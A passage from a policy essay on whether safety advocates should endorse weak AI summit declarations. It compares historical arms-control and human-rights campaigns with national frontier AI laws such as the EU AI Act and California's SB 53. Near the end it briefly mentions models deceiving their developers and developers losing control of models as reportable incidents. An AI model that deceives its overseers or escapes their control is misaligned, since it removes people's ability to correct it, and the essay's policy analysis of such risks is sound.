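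Britain is the most likely exception. It hosted the first summit, its public heard the most about it, and by mid-2025 it had still passed no law specifically on frontier AI. But Rishi Sunak had said the week before Bletchley that his government would not rush to regulate, so the summit can't have caused his reluctance, though it may have made the position easier to defend. The first place to look for evidence of reassurance is the British parliamentary debates of 2024, which would show whether any members opposed a bill because of what had been agreed at Bletchley.

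The reaction to Paris suggests that a very weak text may not reassure anyone that governments have AI under control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Transformer that the leaked draft's silence on catastrophic risk was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A column in the Taipei Times (2025) complained about ambiguous pledges and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who called them "a step backwards".

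The declarations most likely to reassure people are the ones that sound serious. At Bletchley, states wrote about catastrophic harm and promised to work together, and a busy legislator could reasonably have concluded that work was under way. The wording that safety advocates would most like to see in Geneva could therefore also reassure people most if no action follows. This is only a possibility. There is no direct evidence that any summit text has reassured the public or a parliament, and the legislative record mildly suggests the opposite.

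### Displacement

In 2020, Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who studies environmental negotiations, described "empty institutions", which governments deliberately set up without the power to make policy. A government can then answer calls for action by pointing to the existing institution, which makes it easier to refuse to create one with that power.

The AI summits lack power, but they displaced a stronger body only if one was a real possibility and governments turned it down because of the summits. One proposal for such a body did go into the preparations for the Paris summit. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had backed a French commission's call for a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The summit ended without one. Too little support from governments is a simpler explanation for this than displacement by the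 summit's statement. Washington in particular would have been very unlikely to join.

The risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul are a better candidate for work that the summits displaced. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls the summit series "a natural venue" for agreeing on them, so anyone who wanted international thresholds in 2024 had good reason to wait for the Paris summit, where governments dropped the plan. But the summits displaced this work only if another group of governments would have done it in the meantime, and governments that dropped the subject so easily probably weren't keen to take it up elsewhere.

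UN work on AI has grown alongside the summits. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and on the day Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, António Guterres announced that all 40 members were in place, as Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reports. In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister from India, told them that the UN was the right place to reach consensus, according to *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). India had hosted a summit in the rival series less than five months earlier. Kratsios criticised the UN dialogue because he opposes global governance of AI, and he did not suggest that the summits made the dialogue unnecessary.

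AI Now has one observation that does fit displacement. The heads of the big technology companies come to the summits while they "studiously" ignore other global forums on AI. A chief executive who gives international governance two days a year may well spend both at a summit. But without the summits, the same people might not attend any forum. So displacement of attention is plausible, but there is no good example yet of the summits displacing a stronger institution.

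### Co-optation and corporate capture

Co-optation means bringing outsiders into an organisation to avert a threat from them. The sociologist Philip Selznick made the idea famous with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. The agency gave established local farming interests a share in its work, and in return they stopped threatening it. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with leading scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power.

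At the summits, the worry is that advocates who receive an invitation, a speaking slot or a minister's phone number will hold back to avoid losing it. Selznick later raised a version of this worry in a talk on the book's fiftieth anniversary, warning against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015, *On Sustaining Research Agendas*).

Tegmark's statements around the Paris summit are a small test of co-optation, because he had the kind of relationship with the host that could lead to it. Before the summit opened, he told AFP that France had been "a wonderful champion of international collaboration", The News International reported. His institute was also backing a platform, launched around the summit, that maps major risks from AI. When the summit's statement came out, he said that it "completely ignores the scientific and political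 consensus" on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, according to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*. He praised the host while it could still change the text and attacked the text afterwards, roughly as an advocate who wanted influence without endorsement would.

Russell does seem to have become milder. In Paris he spoke of negligence, and a year later he told Fortune that any company commitments at all in New Delhi were "a good sign". But he was judging a declaration by governments in Paris and a set of company promises in New Delhi, and expectations had fallen a long way in between. In the same comment he said he hoped for binding international agreements, so he still wanted more from governments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was blunter about New Delhi. He said that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than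 ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

These examples come from people who spoke to reporters, so they leave out any advocate who decided to say nothing. Small groups also risk more by speaking out than Tegmark or Russell, who will still be invited to some events whatever they say. The public record therefore shows that well-known advocates have kept criticising the summits, but not whether less prominent ones have gone quiet.

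Critics of corporate capture think companies, rather than advocates, have gained the most from access to the summits. AI Now notes that the organisers have consistently reserved the second day for closed meetings between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a similar pattern in New Delhi, where the organisers let in far more people than at earlier summits but kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions on the day the technology chief executives attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, raised this on a panel that the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. The summit also fell at Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

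Alanoca and Okolo are concerned about language as well as access. They report the journalist Karen Hao's view that companies were taking control of what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean. A chief executive can say he supports regulation but mean only voluntary standards. If nobody objects, a minister may start using the word the same way.

Research on public bodies makes this plausible. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* examined five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found support for the idea that an organisation's partners can pull its work towards its better-off clients. The study was not about diplomacy, so it can only suggest what to look for. At the summits, the partners with money and products to offer are companies, and the agenda moved from testing dangerous models towards adoption and investment, which suits them. The change also suits hosts who want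 data centres, so it does not prove capture.

For an advocate, the capture critique and the co-optation critique lead to different advice. Critics whom an organisation puts in a distant room at the end of the week have little to lose, so they have little reason to censor themselves, but they also have no influence. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda in Geneva and to get help with visas and travel costs. They also warn about AI for Good, which will run back to back with the Geneva summit and drew almost half of its 2025 speakers from technology companies.

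AI Now didn't advise a boycott either. It planned a series of conversations with two partner organisations to challenge the New Delhi agenda from outside. But its aims differ from those of safety advocates. It complains that the Bletchley and Seoul texts dealt with a "narrow band" of future risks and neglected labour, competition and children's safety, while safety advocates regard those texts as the best the summits have produced. Both can agree that unenforceable promises may mislead people but disagree about what a good summit would replace them with.

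### Would the race continue without the declarations?

National AI races would probably continue at much the same speed even if summit declarations were stronger. Companies build frontier AI because they expect to make money from it and fear losing to each other. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. A board seems unlikely to cut a budget of that size because a declaration used firmer language. Governments also have military reasons to race. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and their surveillance. A state that believes this will want to stay ahead whether or not anyone approves.

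The record of who signed supports this reply. The United States kept competing whether it signed or refused, and China did not obviously change its pace after deciding not to sign in Seoul. If signing a weak declaration made racing much easier, refusing to sign should have had some disadvantage. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement and used the summit to argue for less regulation, and neither seems to have hurt it.

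Refusing to sign is also ambiguous, so we can't learn which governments wanted more safety by counting signatures. The British government said that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security, which sounds like a complaint that it was too weak. John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought that Britain was aligning itself with the United States and already preferred a less cautious approach than the EU, which would be nearly the opposite reason for refusing.

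The reply leaves some room for approval to matter, because governments need votes for public money, data centres and exemptions from regulation, and some of those votes are close. Approval would help most in democracies with a strong opposition and a government that is sensitive to the charge of recklessness. That could describe summit hosts such as Britain or France better than the United States or China. But Fortune reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so approval probably has the least effect in the two countries most important to the race.

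The weak Paris text did not necessarily contribute to the investment and deregulation that followed it, although critics sometimes infer this from the order of events. A third factor could have caused all three. A new American government took office three weeks before the summit, and the same policy led it to oppose safety rules, resist references to risk in the text and promote its companies abroad. The race may also have caused the weak text. Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit had largely followed its host's national priorities. France wanted AI companies and investment, so it organised a summit that promoted them, and a statement that made investors nervous would have worked against that aim.

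Showing that a declaration itself had an effect would require comparing otherwise similar cases, such as two countries with similar governments and AI industries, only one of which signed. Few such pairs exist, because there have been only four summits and nearly all the major AI powers attended most of them.

### An advocate's endorsement, and how to test its effect

An advocate's endorsement matters much less than a state's signature. Other governments notice when a state signs, and its ministers may have to explain the decision at home, while an advocacy group's statement may reach only a few officials and journalists. If 89 signatures have at most a modest effect on how acceptable the race looks, an advocate's endorsement can add only a little.

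Advocates' praise could matter most by reassuring legislators who don't follow AI closely, since they may judge a summit by how people known for worrying about AI react. In Paris those people were furious, and the coverage reflected it. If Russell, Tegmark and the larger safety organisations had all praised the statement, a sceptical minister could have quoted them against anyone who wanted a law. Praise from a small group would add little to this effect, but a famous scientist's might add a fair amount, and joint praise from many advocates would add more. A group should take this risk seriously when it gets nothing for its praise, but the risk isn't large enough to rule out praising a text that contains something useful.

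Researchers could test this before Geneva with a survey experiment. They would randomly assign a few thousand voters, and if possible several hundred legislators and their staff, to read one of five short news reports. One report would not mention the summit. The other four would describe either a weakly or a strongly worded declaration, with safety advocates either praising or criticising it. Participants would then say how urgent they think binding rules on frontier AI are and how far they trust their government to handle the risks. Because assignment is random, differences between the groups would show the effect of the reports. The experiment would also test whether strong wording reassures people more than weak wording does. It could not show how long the effect lasts after people read other news about AI.

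The other mechanisms would take longer to test. For approval, researchers could collect national AI strategies, budget speeches and parliamentary debates from 2021 onwards and record every time a speaker used a summit text to defend promoting AI or to argue for restricting it. Both uses matter, because backbenchers might quote a declaration in favour of a law more often than ministers quote it in favour of racing. The best evidence on displacement would be interviews with negotiators who had proposed a stronger body and could report the reasons other governments gave for refusing it. To test co-optation, researchers would need to compare public statements from before and after the summit by groups that were invited and similar groups that asked for an invitation and didn't get one. The organisers' files already contain some of that material, and the Swiss government could make the comparison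 far easier by recording who applied to attend in Geneva and who got in.

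## What happened to earlier campaigns that stayed in weak forums or left them?

Campaigners on weapons and human rights have faced much the same choice as AI safety advocates. Landmine and cluster munition campaigners left a forum that decided by consensus and got treaties, but the largest military powers did not join them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons kept working in that forum and still have no treaty. Opponents of nuclear testing accepted a partial ban in 1963. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc quoted a non-binding 1975 text against the governments that had signed it.

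### Landmines

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and its members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they revised the protocol on mines. The new rules allowed armies to use only mines that detectors could find, and required mines scattered from aircraft to destroy themselves after a time. But armies could still use mines, and governments could delay the main requirements for nine years. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban and rejected the protocol as far too weak.

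The campaign could not make a treaty by itself, but Canada was willing to host the signing of one. In October 1996 it invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by asking them to return within about a year to sign a ban. The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, another body in Geneva that works by consensus. The sympathetic governments went ahead anyway and met in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let them settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined the talks after all and asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The others refused, the United States declined to sign, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa that December.

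Under the treaty, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all the mined land they knew of, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor. The ban now binds 162 countries, and 157 of them report having no stockpile. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, so it is reporting on its own success, but it also lists violations, including stockpiles that Greece and Ukraine still hold.

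China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states outside the treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The stigma still seemed to affect some of them for about two decades. The United States kept its stockpile but used almost no antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, even while fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. That restraint has since weakened. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that the United States supplied mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, and the latest Monitor lists it as a "possible" user, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

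Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured less than half as many people in 2013 as in 1999. Annual casualties have since risen, to at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. About half of those were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. Casualties are a poor measure of whether the ban works, though, because people are still stepping on mines laid before their country joined, and in Syria the number rose partly because refugees were going home.

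The Mine Ban Treaty lost its first members in 2025 and 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five border Russia and cited the threat to their security. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. It has since made and used new mines, dropping some from drones.

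These withdrawals are serious, but no country left during the treaty's first 26 years in force, and the five that did are about 3% of its members. Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own. The countries that left had the most reason to fear Russia, a neighbour that had never joined. The ban therefore held up well in Mozambique and Croatia despite Russia's absence from the treaty, but weakened along Russia's border once war seemed possible there.

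Landmines differ from frontier AI in two ways that made it easier to leave the forum. First, many armies regarded mines as useful but replaceable, so they could give them up without losing much. Second, a country that clears its mines can use the land again whatever Russia or China does, whereas a country with no frontier developer gets almost no protection from promising not to build dangerous AI.

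### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. In November 2006 CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then followed Canada's example from ten years earlier and invited willing governments to Oslo. In May 2008, after about fifteen months of talks, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin.

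A little over 110 states have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing nearly 180 million smaller explosives. Britain, France, Germany and Japan belong to both this treaty and the landmine ban, so the campaigns that left the CCW did win over militaries of some importance. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of both. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, before it left the landmine treaty.

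The stigma reached at least one company in a country that never joined the convention. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said in 2016 that it would stop making them. It cited falling orders and the political climate, so the convention was probably only part of the reason.

Leaving the CCW also gave campaigners an unexpected advantage inside it. In 2011 the United States and several other large producers proposed a weaker CCW protocol, which would have banned older cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. The campaigners urged governments to reject it because it would have made continued use look lawful. About fifty states opposed it, most of them already committed to the stronger treaty, and that was more than enough to block it under the same consensus rule that had protected the producers in 2006. A government is therefore much easier to persuade to block a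 weak text if it already has a better one to defend.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. CCW members have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. Stop Killer Robots, the campaigners' main coalition, wants a binding treaty, as do many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a press release calling for treaty talks, describes the treaty they want, which would ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The release names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that most often used the CCW's consensus rule to block negotiations.

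The obvious time to leave was December 2021, when a CCW review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. Members agreed only to "consider proposals" over ten days of meetings the following year. A US proposal to spend two years working on a voluntary code of conduct had received little support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) concluded that countries needed "a different avenue" and pointed to the landmine and cluster munition treaties. It also opposed voluntary measures, arguing that they would prepare the way for widespread use of the weapons. Brazil, Chile and Mexico jointly said they were willing to consider another route, according to Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Fortune (2021) reported that some campaigners hoped New Zealand might act as host, as Canada and Norway had for the earlier treaties.

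No government took on that role. In November 2026 New Zealand and six other countries were still proposing negotiations inside the CCW. The record does not show why no government hosted, but two reasons seem likely. Only 40 countries had called for new law by the end of 2021, compared with the 122 that signed in Ottawa. Then in February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and European defence ministries that might have supported a ban began to see drones as necessary.

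Campaigners also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It led to a two-day meeting in New York the following May, attended by officials from 96 countries. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed another resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted for the next one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These totals overstate how many governments would work for a treaty, since a vote in New York commits them to very little. When the CCW's expert group met in September 2026, 76 states said they supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW members, a narrow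 majority of the 128.

The same expert group produced the best evidence in favour of staying. Its members, including Russia and the United States, agreed on a report that describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists cuts that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on. The report no longer covers the weapons' design and development. It refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to all international law, and it does not mention ethics, predictability, reliability or whether anyone can explain what a system did.

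Campaigners still thought the report was enough to begin negotiations. Later that month, six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and others held a forum in New York. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the forum that the report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor", and Austria's foreign minister said that the November review conference "must now decide to begin negotiations". Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the event, which the institute co-sponsored.

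The review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in a personal account that the whole week's work was informal as a result (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). After talks that ran overnight into 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, without using the word "negotiate". Rauf said that they also dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

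Russia seems to have obstructed the UN talks on autonomous weapons more than the United States did, though both opposed binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent tougher limits, while the Americans did not support legally binding rules. More than a hundred states favoured a treaty. The advocacy groups described in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* also put most of the blame on Russia. American support might still not have produced a treaty, because Russia could have blocked one alone. It is also unclear how the United States would have acted if Russia had not obstructed the talks.

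Nakamitsu and the Swiss ambassador who presided both called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They have a case, because the expert group can now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, which the CCW had not allowed in the previous twelve years. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, told CNA that the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Her view fits the record better, because the 2021 conference had also used the word "elaborate", the consensus rule is unchanged, and neither Russia nor the United States has signaled that it will accept in 2028 what it refused in 2026.

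The ICRC now wants states to find a way to act on the October vote in the General Assembly. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* also points to joint calls for regulation from regional groups of states in Latin America and Africa. Rauf said that the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to leave the CCW if it stays blocked, but that this depends on their political will and on what the next two years produce. Governments have threatened to leave since 2021 but haven't done it, so Russia has little reason to take the threat seriously.

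The General Assembly can start treaty talks that no single state can veto. It did so for nuclear weapons, and at the resulting conference in 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning them. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. The countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably also stay out of a treaty made this way, but it might still influence middle-sized armies and their suppliers, as the cluster munitions treaty did.

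Campaigners against autonomous weapons have therefore stayed for twelve years, during which the weapons went from prototypes to some use in war, and have obtained a partial text that Russia and the United States have accepted. It is hard to say whether leaving in 2021 would have worked better. The landmine campaign could show legislators thousands of amputees, while autonomous weapons had few known victims in 2021. But the autonomous weapons campaign is more similar than the landmine campaign to the situation of safety advocates at the AI summits, because the states that would have to accept limits are the ones that lead in the technology.

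### The 1963 test ban

The movement against nuclear testing in the 1950s grew mainly out of fear of fallout. Open-air tests spread radioactive material that ended up in milk and children's teeth, and the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the best-known American group, ran newspaper advertisements about it. Most campaigners wanted to end all testing as a first step towards disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections of suspicious underground tremors to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and the United States wanted at least seven. In the summer of 1963 they settled with Britain on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground. SANE supported it. Norman Cousins, one of its founders, had carried messages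 between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped organise the public campaign for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the American military chiefs made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests.

Testing increased after the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 520 tests between them up to the end of 1962, and nearly 1,200 from 1964 until they stopped in the early 1990s. The later period was longer, but each country's yearly average also rose slightly, although neither again tested as often as it had in 1962. The parties did stop testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined steeply. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. So the treaty solved the health problem that had brought most people into the movement, but it did not slow the development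 of new warheads.

The American movement shrank quickly after that. In 1959, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, but by the mid-1960s only 16% did. In a 1984 article, *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer argued that concern fell because the treaty gave people the illusion that the danger was receding, and because the bomb became less vivid once tests took place out of sight. This is the best-known historical example of a weak agreement reassuring the public.

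Besides the treaty, Boyer cited hopes for civilian nuclear power, theories of deterrence that made the arms race look stable and best left to experts, and the Vietnam War, which took up activists' energy from 1965. SANE itself turned to opposing the war. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may also have contributed, because the superpowers had come close to war and then visibly drawn back. Britain's similar movement, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, was already losing supporters before the treaty was signed, which suggests that at least part of the decline would have happened without it. The treaty probably did reassure many Americans, especially those who had worried mostly about their children's milk, but it's impossible to say how much of the fall in public concern it caused.

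It is also unclear whether SANE should have held out for a stronger treaty. If it had opposed the 1963 treaty, the result would probably have been more fallout, because the dispute over inspections had nothing to do with a lack of public pressure. SANE could more easily have avoided building so much of its support on a harm that a partial deal could remove. A safety group that campaigns mainly on deepfakes could lose its supporters in the same way after a law on deepfakes, even though the risk from the most capable systems would be unchanged.

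The partial treaty did leave campaigners a promise they could use. In its preamble, the three governments said they were seeking an end to all nuclear tests and would continue negotiations. Other states quoted that promise for decades, and in 1991 they forced a conference on turning the treaty into a complete ban. The United States and Britain, which could veto amendments, blocked the change. Governments adopted a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force.

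### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every state in Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding. The Soviet leaders wanted it because it recognised Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange they promised to respect freedom of thought and conscience and to help divided families reunite. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record how the government was breaking those promises. Similar groups followed elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, and an American one, Helsinki Watch, later grew into Human Rights Watch. The groups could document violations because the promises covered specific acts toward particular people, such as refusing an exit visa to someone's wife. The signatories had also agreed to publish the text at home, so a Soviet citizen could quote it from an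 official newspaper. They had agreed to meet again to review progress too, so Western delegations could read out the names of prisoners at those meetings. The authorities jailed Orlov and many others, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. Historians disagree about how much the groups contributed to the later collapse of communist rule, since economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions were also major causes. But the groups made the Act a lasting embarrassment for the Soviet government, though many Western critics had dismissed it as a concession to Moscow.

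### What separates the cases

Three conditions explain most of the difference between these results.

| Case | Could it work without the states that refused? | Did stigma affect those states? | Was there a promise specific enough to quote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Mostly, except for Russia's neighbours | Some of them, for about two decades | Yes: a total ban, with deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land |
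| Cluster munitions | Mostly | Little in wartime; perhaps one American manufacturer | Yes: a total ban, with similar deadlines |
| Autonomous weapons | Doubtful, because leading developers refuse | Unknown, as there is no ban yet | No: only a plan to "elaborate" an instrument |
| 1963 test ban | No, but Washington and Moscow joined | France and China eventually stopped open-air tests | Yes on open-air tests; only a general aim for the rest |
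| Helsinki | No, but Moscow signed | Does not apply | Yes: named freedoms and family visits |

The most important condition is whether the agreement can work without the states that refuse to join. Campaigners could leave the CCW over landmines because most of the benefit went to the countries that signed. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear testing, where an agreement without the United States and the Soviet Union would have been nearly worthless. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so a treaty that neither joins could not directly limit the most capable systems. It might still be useful if its members controlled a market or a part of the supply chain that the leading companies need.

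Stigma can make up for some absences, but it has worked best against weapons that armies could do without. The United States gave up using mines when it had good substitutes, while Poland and Finland decided they wanted mines back when they expected to need them. Governments and companies regard frontier AI as one of the most valuable technologies, so stigma against building it in general is likely to be weak. Stigma could be stronger against a narrow practice that few people would defend in public, such as releasing a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons.

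The value of staying in a weak forum depends mostly on whether its agreements contain specific promises. Campaigners can use such promises even if no court enforces them, as the Helsinki groups did, and as watchdogs did on a smaller scale when they graded AI companies against the frameworks promised in Seoul. The New Delhi declaration contains almost no such promises. The lapsed Seoul plan for risk thresholds is much more useful because it had a deadline. Advocates could ask each government that agreed to it what its proposal was, without needing a new declaration in Geneva.

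## What would the same effort achieve in national law?

A specific promise is worth more when a court can enforce it, which is the main reason to work on national law instead of a summit text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state legislature can impose duties on most of the leading Western developers. A California law needs approval from two legislative chambers and the governor instead of dozens of governments, and the state can fine companies that break it.

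A law like California's SB 53 would have settled the dispute over Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. Google would be breaking the law if it were as late today with a model that SB 53 covers.

### National strategies instead of treaties

In *What AI Summits Are For*, an essay from the week of the New Delhi summit, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that "the best international AI policy is to fix national strategies". He expects no international governance to come out of the summits. AI now comes up wherever governments discuss security or the economy, so a forum devoted to AI has no special claim to govern it. He also writes that the United States and China will make the decisions about the technology itself and will fight off other countries' attempts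 to set its pace.

Safety advocates can accept this view of the summits without sharing Leicht's aims. He writes mostly about "middle powers", countries that have no frontier developer but enough economic or institutional weight to matter. He wants them to adopt AI quickly, secure access to the best models, and hold positions in the supply chain that give them leverage. He hopes for import deals, industrial policy and adoption plans. Leicht and his co-author Sam Winter-Levy worry that such countries will face the risks of AI and miss most of the benefits, but they want to solve this more by strengthening the countries than by restraining the developers.

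If the US and Chinese governments will decide how companies develop frontier AI, a law in Canada or Brazil can protect people from some uses of it but will do little about the most capable systems. The case for national law is therefore a case for law in the few places where the leading companies want to sell, including the United States, some of its states, and the European Union. Advocates outside these places, such as a group in Nairobi, can't easily lobby California's legislators, but their own government at least takes part in the talks at a summit.

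### The laws so far

The table compares three laws. Two use the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model as a rough measure of its power, and the EU uses the same measure to presume that a model poses the most serious kind of risk. The California entries, except the penalty, come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
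|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU; the strictest duties normally begin at 10^25 operations | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk assessments with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
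| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, and California has passed its second, SB 813. Senator Jerry McNerney designed SB 813 around state-approved private bodies that check developers' safety work.

The European penalty is much larger than the American ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It has had these powers only since August, so there is little record to judge them by.

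The European rules were nearly weaker. In November 2023, about two weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models instead of binding rules with penalties. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties and largely got them. Allies in the Parliament helped advocates more that month than the three countries' signatures on the declaration did.

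### One bill from draft to signature

SB 53 was the second attempt. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to suggest an alternative. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their advice.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists three sponsors: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it. Other AI safety groups, trade unions and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three larger business associations said they would oppose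 it unless Wiener changed it.

He changed it a good deal. The committee lists more than a dozen ways in which the bill became narrower to answer opponents' concerns, including these:

- It no longer required independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue at which the main duties begin rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost the protection for whistleblowers, which now covers only certain employees.
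- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.
- Several kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.

Under the last of these, a developer has to report the theft of its model's trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy, only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading American model, the theft alone would not oblige the developer to tell California. A developer likewise has to report a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

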